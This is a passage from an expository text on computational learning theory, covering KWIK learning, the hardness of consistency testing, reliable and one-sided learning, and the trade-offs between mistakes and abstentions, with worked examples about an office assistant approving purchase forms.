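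When labels are noisy, the learner cannot be certain, because one wrong label could eliminate the target. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies thresholds with injected inputs when each label is flipped with probability η below 1/2. Its algorithm still abstains whenever the surviving cut-offs disagree, but it discards a cut-off only after enough labels have counted against it. For fixed η, the expected number of mistakes stays bounded as T grows, and the expected number of abstentions on random inputs is on the order of log² T, compared with log T when every label is correct.

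## The computing time of a learner that must be certain

Before the assistant answers a request, she has to check that no rule still on her list would make the answer wrong. The number of abstentions doesn't measure this work. Li and colleagues call a class *efficiently* KWIK learnable only if the number of abstentions over the whole run and the computing time for each prediction are both polynomial.

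A learner's computing time can be low while its number of abstentions is high, or the reverse. Memorization looks up an input almost instantly but abstains on every new one. Enumeration learns the parities of 100 variables with at most 100 abstentions, but it starts with 2^100 rules to check. At a billion rules per second, its first prediction would take about 40 trillion years.

### Testing whether the rules agree

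When a form x arrives, the assistant needs to know whether any rule that fits her records approves x, and whether any such rule refuses it. Enumeration answers both questions by checking every rule in H, and Sayedi and colleagues point out that H usually contains exponentially many rules.

She can answer each question without the whole list by solving a *consistency problem*, which means deciding whether any rule in H fits all of a given set of labeled inputs. She can add x to her records with the label "approve" and look for a rule that fits, then do the same with "refuse". A fast algorithm for the consistency problem therefore gives her a fast test.

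The reverse also holds. With a fast test for agreement, she could find out whether any rule fits m given labels. She would add the labels to her records one at a time, first testing whether the surviving rules agree on each form. If they all agree on the opposite of the given label, no rule fits. If this never happens, some rule fits all m labels.

Finding out whether any rule fits the records can be much easier than counting the rules that do. For linear classifiers, finding weights that fit the records is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. An assistant who guesses with the majority must compare the volumes of two sets of weights. Sayedi and colleagues note that computing such a volume exactly is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, though a fast randomized algorithm can approximate it. For this class, certainty takes less computing than an exact majority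 vote, but the class is infinite, so the number of abstentions has no limit.

### Linear functions and parities

For parities, the learner can use *Gaussian elimination* to test whether a new input is a sum of stored ones. It stores inputs whose first 1s are all in different positions. Suppose it has stored 1101 with the light on and 0111 with the light off, and then receives 1010. Its first 1 is in position 1, so the learner adds 1101 modulo 2 and gets 0111. The first 1 is now in position 2, so the learner adds 0111 and gets 0000. The new input is therefore the sum of the two stored ones, and adding their labels gives "on".

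If the input had been 0011, the learner would have abstained and stored it with its label, because no stored input has its first 1 in position 3. If an input cancels only partly, the learner abstains and stores what remains, with the label adjusted in the same way.

With n variables, the learner never stores more than n inputs, so a prediction takes about n² steps. The same method learns linear functions using ordinary arithmetic, so both classes are efficiently KWIK learnable.

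Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* uses the same test for PQ-learning, where the inputs after training may come from a new distribution. Its parity learner rejects every input that isn't a sum of training inputs. The method depends on correct labels, because an error in one stored label affects every prediction that uses it. No one knows a fast algorithm for learning parities with random label errors, and several cryptographic systems rely on this problem being hard.

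### Monotone conjunctions

The test for monotone conjunctions is also simple. Let P be the set of boxes ticked on every form the manager has approved so far, or all n boxes if he hasn't approved any. He can't require a box outside P.

If x has every box in P ticked, it satisfies every surviving rule. If not, it fails at least one surviving rule, the one that requires all of P. That rule fits the approvals by the definition of P, and it fits the refusals because it requires every box that the manager's own rule requires.

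To see whether any surviving rule approves x, the assistant only has to try the strictest candidate, which requires exactly the boxes that are both in P and ticked on x. If a form the manager refused has all of those boxes ticked, this rule would have approved it, and so would every looser candidate. No surviving rule then approves x, so the assistant can safely refuse it.

Suppose the form has four boxes (cheap, planned, urgent and local). The manager has approved a form with every box ticked except "urgent", and refused one with only "cheap" and "urgent" ticked.

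| Boxes ticked on the new form | Of these, boxes in P | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, planned, urgent, local | Cheap, planned, local | Approve, because all of P is ticked |
| Cheap | Cheap | Refuse, because the refused form also had "cheap" ticked |
| Cheap, planned | Cheap, planned | ⊥ |

Comparing x with one stored refusal takes n steps, but the number of stored refusals can grow exponentially in n. The assistant can throw away a refused form if another refused form has all the same ticks and more. Even so, with twenty boxes she might have to keep 184,756 forms, one for each way to tick ten boxes. With a hundred boxes, she might have to keep about 10^29.

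Better bookkeeping can't fix this. If she abstains only when she has to, her answer on a form with ten ticks depends on whether the manager has already refused that form. There are 184,756 such forms, so her records need at least one bit for each. The test for conjunctions is slow only because the learner has asked so many questions, and a faster computer wouldn't reduce their number.

### When finding any consistent rule is hard

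Now suppose the manager has three lists of requirements and approves any form that meets every requirement on at least one list. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a *3-term DNF* (for "disjunctive normal form"). Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that finding a 3-term DNF that fits a given set of labeled forms is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

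The proof turns map coloring into a consistency problem. It starts with a map and asks whether three colors are enough to color it so that no two neighboring countries match. Each country gets a box on the form. For each country, the manager has approved the form with only that country's box blank. For each pair of neighbors, he has refused the form with only their two boxes blank.

A valid coloring gives three lists that fit. The red list requires every box to be filled in except those of the red countries, and the other two lists follow the same rule for their colors. The form of each red country passes the red list, and every form with two neighbors' boxes blank fails it, because two neighbors can't both be red.

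Conversely, three lists that fit give a valid coloring, in which each country gets the color of a list that approves its form. If one list approved the forms of two neighbors, it would require neither of their boxes, so it would also approve the form with both boxes blank, which the manager refused.

A fast agreement test would solve the consistency problem quickly, so the test is NP-hard too. That alone doesn't rule out an efficient KWIK learner, which could abstain whenever it can't finish the test. But this class contains every monotone conjunction, so any KWIK learner for it must abstain exponentially many times.

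A mistake-bound learner avoids the coloring problem by using a larger class, the conjunctions in which each requirement has at most three alternatives. Any 3-term DNF can be rewritten as such a conjunction. For example, "cheap and planned, or urgent, or local" means the same as "cheap or urgent or local, and planned or urgent or local". Angluin's elimination method learns these conjunctions quickly, with at most 41³ = 68,921 mistakes for twenty boxes. Halving on the original class would make at most 95 mistakes but would have to search up to 3^60 rules.

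A KWIK learner can also use a larger class without making wrong predictions, because the larger class still contains the target. However, it then has to abstain whenever one of the extra rules disagrees.

The computational difficulty is clearest for managers who require at most k boxes. To find out whether a surviving rule approves x, the assistant must check whether some set of at most k boxes, all in P and ticked on x, includes a blank box from each refused form. This is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard when k can grow with n. She can avoid this problem by ignoring the limit and using the easy check for all monotone conjunctions.

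With twenty boxes and k = 2, ignoring the limit raises the mistake bound from 7 to at most 20, and the number of abstentions from 210 to at least 786,432. The adversary forces that many abstentions by choosing a manager with two requirements and sending all the forms he refuses, from fewest ticks to most. A larger class can therefore save a mistake-bound learner time with a modest increase in mistakes, while a KWIK learner may lose the whole benefit of knowing that the rule is simple.

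### Rules that look random

Some classes, such as *pseudorandom function families*, cannot be learned quickly under any of the three standards. Such a family has one yes/no function of n bits for each secret n-bit key. Each function is quick to compute with its key, but without the key no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the function from a random one, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see their labels. These families exist exactly when one-way functions do. The tree in Blum's construction gives such a family if each input contains only a leaf's number, without the extra strings that helped his PAC learner.

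If a function is random, a learner cannot infer new labels from those it has seen, so it is right half the time on new inputs. A fast learner that did noticeably better on a pseudorandom function would distinguish it from a random one, which by definition no fast algorithm can do. Fast PAC learning of pseudorandom functions is therefore impossible, and so is fast mistake-bound or KWIK learning, because either kind of learner could be converted into a fast PAC learner.

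As with Blum's class, the obstacle to learning in the PAC or mistake-bound model is computing time, not a lack of information. With 100-bit keys and ε = δ = 5%, 1,447 random examples would be enough for a PAC learner with unlimited computing power.

Recent work finds similar hardness in simpler rules. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers a linear rule that generates an answer over several steps, where the learner sees only the final result. If certain simple pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing, even when the number of steps grows arbitrarily slowly with the input size. It is not known whether the same is true for a fixed number of steps.

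A learner with about 2^n steps can learn any class, because it has time to look at every input. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that if a deterministic algorithm even moderately faster than this could learn all polynomial-size circuits to an error of 49.9% using membership queries, that would imply a lower bound on the difficulty of computing Levin's time-bounded version of Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

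### Few questions, but too much computing

Apparently no one has published a class that has a small KWIK number but that no polynomial-time learner can learn with polynomially many abstentions. Such a class may exist in the literature under another name. A class of pseudorandom functions isn't necessarily an example, because its security doesn't guarantee a small KWIK number.

Public-key encryption suggests that such a gap is possible. Suppose each input is an encrypted "yes" or "no", its label is the original message, and the learner knows the public key. In a scheme that always decrypts correctly, the public key determines the meaning of every valid encrypted message, so only one labeling rule is possible and a learner with unlimited computing power never has to abstain.

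A polynomial-time learner gains nothing from the labels, since it could encrypt messages of its own and label those. If it abstained at most B times, an eavesdropper could use it to break the encryption. She would run it on 4B encrypted messages, placing the one she wants to read at a random position among others she encrypted herself. The learner would abstain on at most a quarter of the messages, so it would correctly decrypt the one she wants to read with probability at least 3/4.

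This example is somewhat artificial because the class description has to include the public key. If the public key were fixed, a programmer could build the matching private key into the learner.

### Reliable rules of thumb

Computing time also matters when a learner needs a safe approximate rule for decisions that no rule in H fits exactly. *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, by Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, assumes random inputs but allows arbitrary labels. A *positive reliable* learner must wrongly approve at most a fraction ε of inputs. Its rate of missed approvals must also be at most ε higher than that of the best rule in H that never approves wrongly. A *negative reliable* learner does the same with the labels reversed. "Reliable" is weaker here than in Rivest and Sloan's work, which allowed no errors.

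A *fully reliable* learner combines the two, answering where they agree and abstaining elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues show that reliable learning is at least as hard as PAC learning and no harder than *agnostic* learning, where the learner must nearly match the most accurate rule in H whatever the labels are.

For monotone conjunctions, the negative side is easy. A rule that never wrongly refuses can require only boxes in P, and requiring all of them gives the fewest wrong approvals. The positive side is much harder, and Kalai and Kanade describe why, crediting earlier work by Bshouty and Burroughs and by Kalai, Kanade and Mansour.

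Suppose the manager has ten lists of requirements and approves half of all requests. Each list is a conjunction satisfied only by requests he approves, and at least one list covers a tenth of his approvals. A positive reliable learner has to find a rule that does about as well. If the assistant approves only the requests that satisfy this rule, she is right on about 55% of all requests.

*Boosting*, a standard technique, can combine many such slightly accurate rules into a very accurate one. A fast positive reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore give a fast PAC learner for every DNF with polynomially many lists. Valiant asked in 1984 whether such a PAC learner exists, and the question is still open. The best known algorithm takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n.

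Durgin and Juba (2018), in *Hardness of improper one-sided learning of conjunctions for all uniformly falsifiable CSPs*, found a more direct argument. It starts from the task of telling whether a long list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" is random or has an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause. The reduction labels the clauses "refuse", then replaces about half of them with fresh random clauses labeled "approve".

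If some assignment satisfies the original list, it defines a rule that approves a clause when the assignment makes every part of that clause false. This rule is a conjunction, because it requires the absence of each part that the assignment makes true. It approves none of the original clauses but about one in eight of the random three-part ones. If the original clauses were random too, the labels would be coin flips and no rule could predict them. A fast learner for conjunctions could therefore tell a satisfiable list from a random one.

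The argument works for any type of constraint that is false when all its parts are false, or when all are true. Learning is hard if even one such type is hard to test in this way, for long enough lists. The evidence is therefore stronger than if it relied on a single problem being hard, and assumptions of that kind have failed before. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys a 2014 result on DNFs with very few terms. Durgin and Juba note that other researchers later disproved the assumptions behind that result.

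A proof that learning is hard, assuming only P ≠ NP, looks unlikely when the learner may output any program. Pitt and Valiant showed that the problem is NP-hard if the learner must output a conjunction. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that an intermediate problem, in which the learner must find an efficient program, is also NP-hard.

Kalai and Kanade showed that reliable learning and PQ-learning are equivalent up to polynomial factors. Fast PQ-learning of conjunctions would therefore give fast PAC learning of DNFs. Conjunctions need only polynomially many examples in the PQ model, so the obstacle there is computing time. In the KWIK model, each check against a stored form is fast, and the obstacle is instead the number of questions.

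Some algorithms are slower than polynomial but much faster than exhaustive search. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) gives an algorithm that learns majority rules (approve if most of the boxes in some set are ticked) fully reliably in time exponential in about √n. Every known method for agnostically learning the same rules takes time exponential in n. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025) speeds up agnostic learning of disjunctions. Disjunctions and conjunctions mirror each other, so the speedup also applies to agnostic learning of conjunctions, and therefore to reliable learning of them.

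The hardness results for conjunctions also allow any distribution of inputs. If the inputs are uniform and the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, an algorithm by Kalai and colleagues achieves positive reliable learning even for DNFs in polynomial time. For linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs, *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy.

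## What a few mistakes, or harmless mistakes, save

When learning singletons on forms with n boxes, a learner that may make no mistakes can have to abstain up to 2^n − 1 times, while one that may make a single mistake never has to abstain. Sayedi and colleagues asked how much allowing mistakes reduces abstentions for other classes. Their learner may make at most k mistakes in total and tries to abstain as rarely as possible. With k = 0, this is KWIK learning. Once k reaches log₂|H|, the learner can follow the majority vote of the hypotheses still consistent with the data and never abstain, so the open question was how many abstentions are needed for values of k in between.

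The manager now has to announce his decision on every form, including those the assistant doesn't ask about, because an assistant who isn't told when she is wrong might repeat the same mistake on the same form forever. In noise-free KWIK learning, the extra announcements made no difference because her predictions were always right.

### One permitted mistake

Suppose the assistant has 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidate rules and may make one mistake. When a form arrives, she counts the remaining rules that approve it and those that refuse it. If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| = 1,024 rules, she predicts the larger group's decision. Otherwise she abstains. Either way, she then hears the manager's decision and crosses off every rule that gave a different one.

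Before her mistake, each abstention removes at least 1,024 rules, whichever label is correct, so she abstains at most 1,024 times. When she makes her mistake, it rules out the larger group and leaves fewer than 1,024 rules. She then uses enumeration and abstains fewer than 1,024 more times. In total she abstains fewer than 2,048 times, while an assistant with no permitted mistakes might need 1,048,575 abstentions.

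The learner risks her one mistake only when being wrong would eliminate nearly all of her remaining rules. The KWIK adversary relied on inputs that split the rules this unevenly, and she can now answer them.

For k mistakes, the cut-off starts at |H|^(k/(k+1)), and she recalculates it after each mistake from the number of surviving rules and the mistakes she has left. With k = 3 and 2^20 rules, it starts at 2^15. She abstains at most 2^20/2^15 = 32 times before her first mistake, which leaves at most 2^15 rules. The cut-off then drops to at most 2^10, and after the second mistake to at most 2^5, with up to 32 abstentions at each stage. After the third mistake she has at most 32 rules left to enumerate, so the total is at most 4 × 32 = 128. The general bound is

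(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

### Dropping eggs

Sayedi and colleagues noticed that this resembles a well-known puzzle. A player has two identical eggs, and may break both, to find the highest floor of a 100-floor building from which an egg survives a fall. The puzzle is to work out how many drops she needs.

With a single egg she would have to go up one floor at a time, because once it breaks she can't test anything else. With two, she can drop the first egg from floor 14, then 27, then 39, with each jump one floor shorter than the last. When it breaks, she uses the second egg to test the floors she skipped in the last jump, starting from the lowest. Each extra drop of the first egg leaves one floor fewer for the second, so she never needs more than 14 drops. For a building with n floors, she needs at most about √(2n) drops.

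A learner with k mistakes left is like a player with k + 1 eggs in the egg-drop puzzle. Once the learner has no mistakes left, it may have to eliminate rules one at a time, just as a player with one egg has to test the floors one by one from the bottom.

The shrinking jumps work here too. The assistant can start by siding with the larger group whenever the smaller one has at most 1,447 rules, rather than 1,024, and lower that limit by one after each abstention. If she errs when the limit is m, she has already abstained 1,447 − m times. At most m rules remain, so she abstains at most m − 1 more times. Her mistake and her abstentions therefore add up to at most 1,447, which is close to √(2|H|), the improved bound that Sayedi and colleagues give.

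### What each further mistake saves

Zhang and Chaudhuri worked out the best possible result for every class and every k. Their *extended Littlestone dimension*, E(V, k), is the number of mistakes and abstentions combined that an adversary can force on a deterministic learner with k permitted mistakes. It is 0 if V contains one rule, and for k = 0 it is the KWIK number. For k ≥ 1 and a finite V with more than one rule,

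E(V, k) = 1 + max over x in DIS(V) and labels y of min(E(V_y, k), E(V_z, k − 1)).

Here z is the opposite label to y, and V_y and V_z are the rules that label x as y and z respectively. The adversary picks x and the label y that it will reveal if the learner abstains. If the learner abstains, it is left with V_y and all k mistakes. If it predicts y, the adversary contradicts it, which leaves V_z and k − 1 mistakes. The learner chooses between these two options, so the formula takes the smaller value. Predicting z would leave it with V_y and k − 1 mistakes, which is no better than abstaining.

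For N thresholds, the recursion has an explicit solution. E is the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. The same sum appears in the egg puzzle, as the number of possible answers that t drops and k + 1 eggs can tell apart. Zhang and Chaudhuri also proved that no class of N rules has a larger value than this, so thresholds are the hardest class of their size for every mistake budget.

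The table gives both results for 2^20 rules. The exact figures count mistakes and abstentions together, while the older bound counts only abstentions.

| Mistakes allowed | Thresholds, exact total | Bound of Sayedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 1,447 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 184 | 304 |
| 3 | 71 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 60 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 |

Allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions by more than a million. Allowing a second reduces the total number of mistakes and abstentions by 1,263, and a third reduces it by 113. With ten mistakes allowed, the total falls to its minimum of 20, which is also the mistake bound for this class. An assistant who would otherwise guess wrong 20 times can therefore replace ten of those mistakes with abstentions without increasing the total.

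### Rules with exceptions

Allowing a few mistakes doesn't always help. Suppose there are twenty boxes, and the manager approves every form except at most three particular ones. If the assistant may make three mistakes, she never has to abstain, because she can approve every form she hasn't already seen him refuse.

If she may make only two mistakes, she has to abstain on at least 1,048,574 forms. The adversary sends each form once. If she abstains, the manager approves the form, and if she predicts, he does the opposite of what she predicted. Every prediction is therefore a mistake, so she can predict at most twice. This means he refuses at most two forms, and any new form could still be the third exception.

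This doesn't contradict the general bound, because the class is large. There are about 1.9 × 10^17 ways to choose up to three exceptions, and the cube root of that number is still more than half a million.

Zhang and Chaudhuri proved the general version for infinitely many inputs and at most l exceptions. A learner that may make l mistakes needs no abstentions, but if it may make even one fewer, the number of abstentions has no limit.

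### A fast learner for warning signs

The general algorithm has to count the surviving rules, which takes too long when there are many. For monotone disjunctions, Sayedi and colleagues found a method that needs no counting. The earlier screening rule is a monotone disjunction because it flags a payment if it shows at least one of certain warning signs.

The learner tracks which signs are known to be part of the rule, which have been cleared, and which are undecided. At the start, all n are undecided. It flags any payment that shows a sign known to be in the rule, and passes any payment whose signs have all been cleared. Both answers are certain. Otherwise, it flags the payment if two or more of its signs are undecided, and abstains if only one is.

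When the learner wrongly flags a payment, none of the signs on that payment can be in the rule, so the mistake eliminates at least two undecided signs. When the learner abstains, the label shows whether the payment's one undecided sign is in the rule. No sign is decided twice, so M mistakes decide at least 2M of the n signs, which leaves at most n − 2M for abstentions. M is therefore at most n/2.

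In this run there are six signs, A to F, and the true rule flags a payment that shows B or E.

| Signs shown | Undecided among them | Learner | Correct answer | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A, C | flag | pass | A and C are not in the rule |
| B, C | B | ⊥ | flag | B is in the rule |
| B, D | D | flag | flag | nothing |
| D, E | D, E | flag | flag | nothing it records |
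| D, F | D, F | flag | pass | D and F are not in the rule |
| A, E | E | ⊥ | flag | E is in the rule |

The learner makes two mistakes and abstains 6 − 2 × 2 = 2 times. With six signs, an adversary could force a KWIK learner to abstain 63 times, or force a learner that never abstains to make six mistakes.

Mistakes and abstentions together never exceed n, so this method beats the best learner that cannot abstain whenever an abstention costs less than a mistake. Suppose a wrong answer costs a bank $100 and sending a payment to a human reviewer costs $10. With twenty signs, the method's worst case is ten mistakes and no abstentions, which costs $1,000. Without the option to abstain, the worst case is twenty mistakes, which costs $2,000.

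### Getting below half

The label in the table's fourth row shows that D or E must be in the rule, but the learner doesn't record this. Sayedi and colleagues' second algorithm uses such facts. If a payment shows exactly two undecided signs and nothing else of interest, the algorithm abstains. If the answer is "flag", it stores the two signs as a pair, at least one of which is in the rule. Any later payment that shows both must be flagged. If the learner later clears one sign of a pair, the other must be in the rule.

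The algorithm risks a wrong flag only when a payment has at least three undecided signs, or has a sign from a stored pair and at least one other unsettled sign. Each mistake therefore settles at least three signs, either by clearing them or by proving that the partner of a cleared sign is in the rule. For n signs, the algorithm makes M ≤ n/3 mistakes and abstains at most 3n/2 − 3M times. With 20 signs, it makes at most six mistakes and abstains at most 30 times.

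Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, showed that for every ε > 0, a fast algorithm can make at most εn mistakes while its number of abstentions grows only linearly in n. Flemotomos (2018), in *The “Knows What It Knows” Learning Model and Extensions*, sketches how this works. With k = 1/ε, the learner stores sets of up to k signs instead of pairs. If a payment shows a small group of signs that is contained in very many stored sets, the learner flags the payment. If the flag is wrong, the learner clears the group, which shrinks all of those sets at once and makes them more informative.

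However, the constant factor is very large. The number of abstentions is on the order of k^(4^(k+1)) times n. For at most n/4 mistakes, this is 4^1024 times n, which exceeds the number of possible payments unless there are over two thousand signs. Below that number, memorization guarantees fewer abstentions and makes no mistakes.

Their second algorithm has more usable bounds. It makes on the order of n·log log n/log n mistakes and abstains on the order of n²·log log n times, and each answer takes a little more than n³ steps. The slow general algorithm has slightly better bounds, with on the order of n/log n mistakes and n² abstentions. For a thousand signs and 100 allowed mistakes, the general algorithm's bound is under 97,000 abstentions, compared with 2^1000 − 1 for a KWIK learner.

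Demaine and Zadimoghaddam also proved that little improvement is possible. If the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n. A fixed number of permitted mistakes therefore can't keep the abstentions polynomial. With twenty signs, permitting one mistake lowers the total to at most 1,447, but that bound doubles with every two signs added. The same results hold for monotone conjunctions, since the two classes mirror each other.

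### Linear classifiers with a margin

There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so the learner can't compare the number of rules on each side. Sayedi and colleagues have it compare volumes instead. Each rule is a list of d weights, or a point in d-dimensional space, and the surviving rules fill a region of that space.

This only works if the region can't shrink forever, and to guarantee that, they assume a *margin*. After scaling every input to length 1, none lies closer than γ to the true boundary. A small enough change to the true weights then leaves every label unchanged, so a small box of weights around the true ones always survives. The starting region has at most

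R = (1 + √d/γ)^d

times the volume of that box. If the learner always sides with the larger volume, each mistake at least halves the region, so it makes at most log₂R mistakes. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, that is 50.

To make at most k mistakes, the learner sets C = R^(1/k). If one side has at most a fraction 1/C of the volume, the learner predicts the other side's answer. Otherwise it abstains. Each mistake divides the volume by at least C, which can happen at most k times. Each abstention removes at least a fraction 1/C of the volume, so there are at most about C·ln R abstentions. In the ten-dimensional example, allowing ten mistakes gives C ≈ 32.6, so the learner abstains only when each side has more than about 3% of the volume, which happens at most 1,119 times.

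These figures assume exact volumes, which take too long to compute. The learner instead estimates them by drawing random points from the surviving region, each representing a rule, and checking how those rules label the input. On the order of C·log T points are enough for a run of T inputs. Sampling errors raise the number of abstentions by a constant factor and leave a small chance that the learner makes more mistakes than allowed.

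The trade-off gets much worse when k is small compared with d. In the same example, a budget of one mistake gives C = R, about 1.4 × 10^15. The bound on abstentions and the number of sample points the learner would need for each prediction are both larger than that.

### When only one kind of error does harm

A mistake budget counts all mistakes equally, but in many offices, approving a purchase that the manager would refuse is far worse than refusing one he would approve. Suppose wrong approvals are forbidden and wrong refusals are only a nuisance. The assistant can then refuse whenever she would have abstained, and the only downside is the number of good requests she turns down.

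The ordinary mistake-bound learner for monotone conjunctions already errs only by refusing good requests, and it does so at most n times. With 20 boxes, that means at most 20 wrong refusals, while a KWIK learner might have to ask 1,048,575 questions to avoid both wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

The same caution works badly for a spending limit. Suppose the possible limits are whole numbers of dollars from 1 to N, and the actual limit is N. An assistant who must never wrongly approve a request can approve only prices up to the highest she has seen the manager approve. If requests arrive for $2, $3, $4 and so on up to $N, she wrongly refuses all N − 1 of them. A KWIK learner would abstain just as many times. Binary search would avoid most of these errors, but it requires being allowed to guess too high.

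Both classes are *closed under intersection*, which means that for any two rules on the list, the rule that approves exactly what both approve is also on the list. For two conjunctions, that rule combines their requirements, and for two spending limits, it is the lower limit. A finite class with this property always has a strictest rule that fits all the approvals so far. The assistant can follow that rule safely, because the manager's own rule approves everything the strictest rule approves.

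Each wrong refusal forces her to switch to a looser rule, so the number of wrong refusals can't exceed the number of steps in the longest *chain* in the class. A chain is a sequence of rules in which each rule approves everything the previous one does and more. For conjunctions, each step in the longest chain drops one requirement, so there are n steps. For thresholds, each step raises the limit by one dollar, so there are N − 1.

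No cautious learner can do better in the worst case. The adversary picks a chain and makes its loosest rule the target. For each step up the chain, it sends a form that the new rule approves and the previous one refuses. The previous rule fits every approval so far, so a cautious learner must refuse the form, which is a mistake because the target approves it. A finite class that is closed under intersection can therefore be learned with few mistakes and one-sided error exactly when all its chains are short.

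Disjunctions are not closed under intersection. If one rule flags payments that show A or B, and another flags those that show A or C, then both rules flag the payments that show A, or both B and C, and no disjunction describes that set. The learner can still follow such combined rules, but chains of them can be exponentially long. A learner that must never wrongly flag a payment might therefore pass 2^n − 1 payments that it should have flagged. But a learner that must never wrongly pass a payment wrongly flags at most n, by the same argument as for conjunctions with the labels exchanged.

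In this table, a "yes" means an approval, a flagged payment or a light that is on. Each class has 2^20 rules.

| Hypothesis class | KWIK number | Wrong "no" answers if every "yes" must be right | Wrong "yes" answers if every "no" must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons | 1,048,575 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Monotone conjunctions | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Monotone disjunctions | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
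| Thresholds | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| Parities | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Before relying on a safe default, a designer has to know which error is harmless and whether the class is easy to learn when the learner may make only that error. An office that approves by a list of requirements can refuse by default with little loss when wrong refusals are harmless. If a wrong refusal is the dangerous error, the same list is as hard to learn as under KWIK.

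Thresholds are hard in this way only when an adversary picks the prices. With random prices, the assistant errs only on good requests above the highest price approved so far. She can therefore expect at most about 14 wrong refusals in the first million requests, compared with up to 28 abstentions if she had to be certain.

Random inputs also make rectangles much easier to learn. In Kivinen's lower bound for rules with a price range and a delivery range, an assistant who had to be certain abstained on half of all requests, however many she had seen. A cautious assistant, who approves only requests inside the smallest rectangle around the examples known to be approved, correctly refuses those requests. With probability at least 1 − δ, (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) random examples are enough to bring her error down to ε. For ε = δ = 5%, that is 351 examples.

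### When a refusal hides the answer

All of this assumes that the assistant finds out when she has wrongly refused a request. She may not, because a refused request often never reaches the manager. Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*. The learner sees the correct label only after it says "yes", just as someone sorting apples finds out whether one is good only by biting into it.

The cautious conjunction learner never improves under these conditions. It says "yes" only when every surviving rule agrees, so it learns nothing new from the label that follows. When it is unsure, it refuses and sees no label. It therefore never drops a requirement and approves only fully ticked forms, even if the manager requires just one box. The bound of n wrong refusals no longer holds, and no other bound replaces it.

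If wrong approvals are the harmless error, hidden labels don't hurt the learner, because it says "yes" whenever it is unsure and so sees the label in every case it could learn from. The screening learner that must never wrongly pass a payment still makes at most n wrong flags.

An assistant who may not approve wrongly can still correct her list by asking the manager now and then. Suppose that whenever a request fails her strict list, she asks him about it with probability 1% and otherwise refuses it. Each time he approves a request she asks about, she drops at least one requirement. On average she refuses 99 good requests before she asks about one. With twenty boxes on the form, she can drop at most 20 requirements, so she can expect at most 1,980 wrong refusals. In a million requests she expects to ask at most 10,000 questions, and she never wrongly approves a request. A KWIK learner could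 need to ask about nearly all of those million requests, provided they were all different.

Sometimes a learner that abstains doesn't get to see the label. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) give the example of a voice assistant that says it doesn't understand. The user has to rephrase the question, and the program isn't told the right response to the original one. In their model the learner sees the label only when it predicts, the reverse of the original KWIK protocol. A learner that must never be wrong can't learn anything this way, because it predicts only when it already knows the answer.

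Their learner is allowed to make mistakes. It loses up to 1 for each mistake and a smaller fixed amount c for each abstention. It chooses among K *experts*, each with its own way of predicting and its own rule for when to abstain. In each round it picks an expert at random, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. If it predicts, it sees every expert's loss, but if it abstains, it sees only the losses of the experts that also abstained. To correct for this, it scales up the losses it sees, by more when it was less likely to see them.

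Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best single expert by at most √(2(c² + 1)·T·ln K), even if an adversary chooses the inputs and labels. With 2,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.2, that is 398, or about 0.04 per round, where a mistake counts as 1. Cortes and colleagues also tested a different algorithm on ten datasets, with inputs drawn at random. On most of them, it performed nearly as well as a comparison program that saw every label, even after abstaining. Neither algorithm assumes that any expert is always right.

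## When the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class

If the manager's real rule isn't on the assistant's list, the assistant can follow the KWIK method perfectly and still give wrong answers with full confidence, without ever finding out.

### Unanimous and wrong

The four candidate rules in the first example were "cheap", "cheap and planned", "cheap or urgent" and "planned". The manager's rule was "cheap and planned". If he also refuses anything urgent, because another department handles urgent purchases, his real rule is "cheap, planned and not urgent", which isn't on the list.

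None of his five decisions in that example would change, so the assistant still abstains three times and is left with only the rule "cheap and planned". When a cheap, planned, urgent request then arrives, she wrongly approves it. She would have made the same mistake if this request had come first, because it satisfies all four rules.

She can't notice this, because a KWIK learner sees a label only after abstaining, and she will never abstain on this form. She can't detect the problem from the labels she does see either. She abstains only when the surviving rules disagree, so at least one rule survives whether the manager approves or refuses the form. Even if he decided each form by tossing a coin, she would be certain of a rule after at most three questions.

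Under realizability, she gains nothing by asking about a request on which all her rules agree. But if the true rule might not be on her list, she can discover that only by asking about such requests. If she asked about a random 1% of them, she would on average wrongly approve 99 urgent ones before the manager corrected her, and she would then learn only that none of her rules is right.

### What the definition requires

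Li and colleagues assumed in 2008 that the target is in the hypothesis class H. Their 2011 definition limits the number of abstentions whether or not the target is in H, but it requires accurate predictions only if the target is in H.

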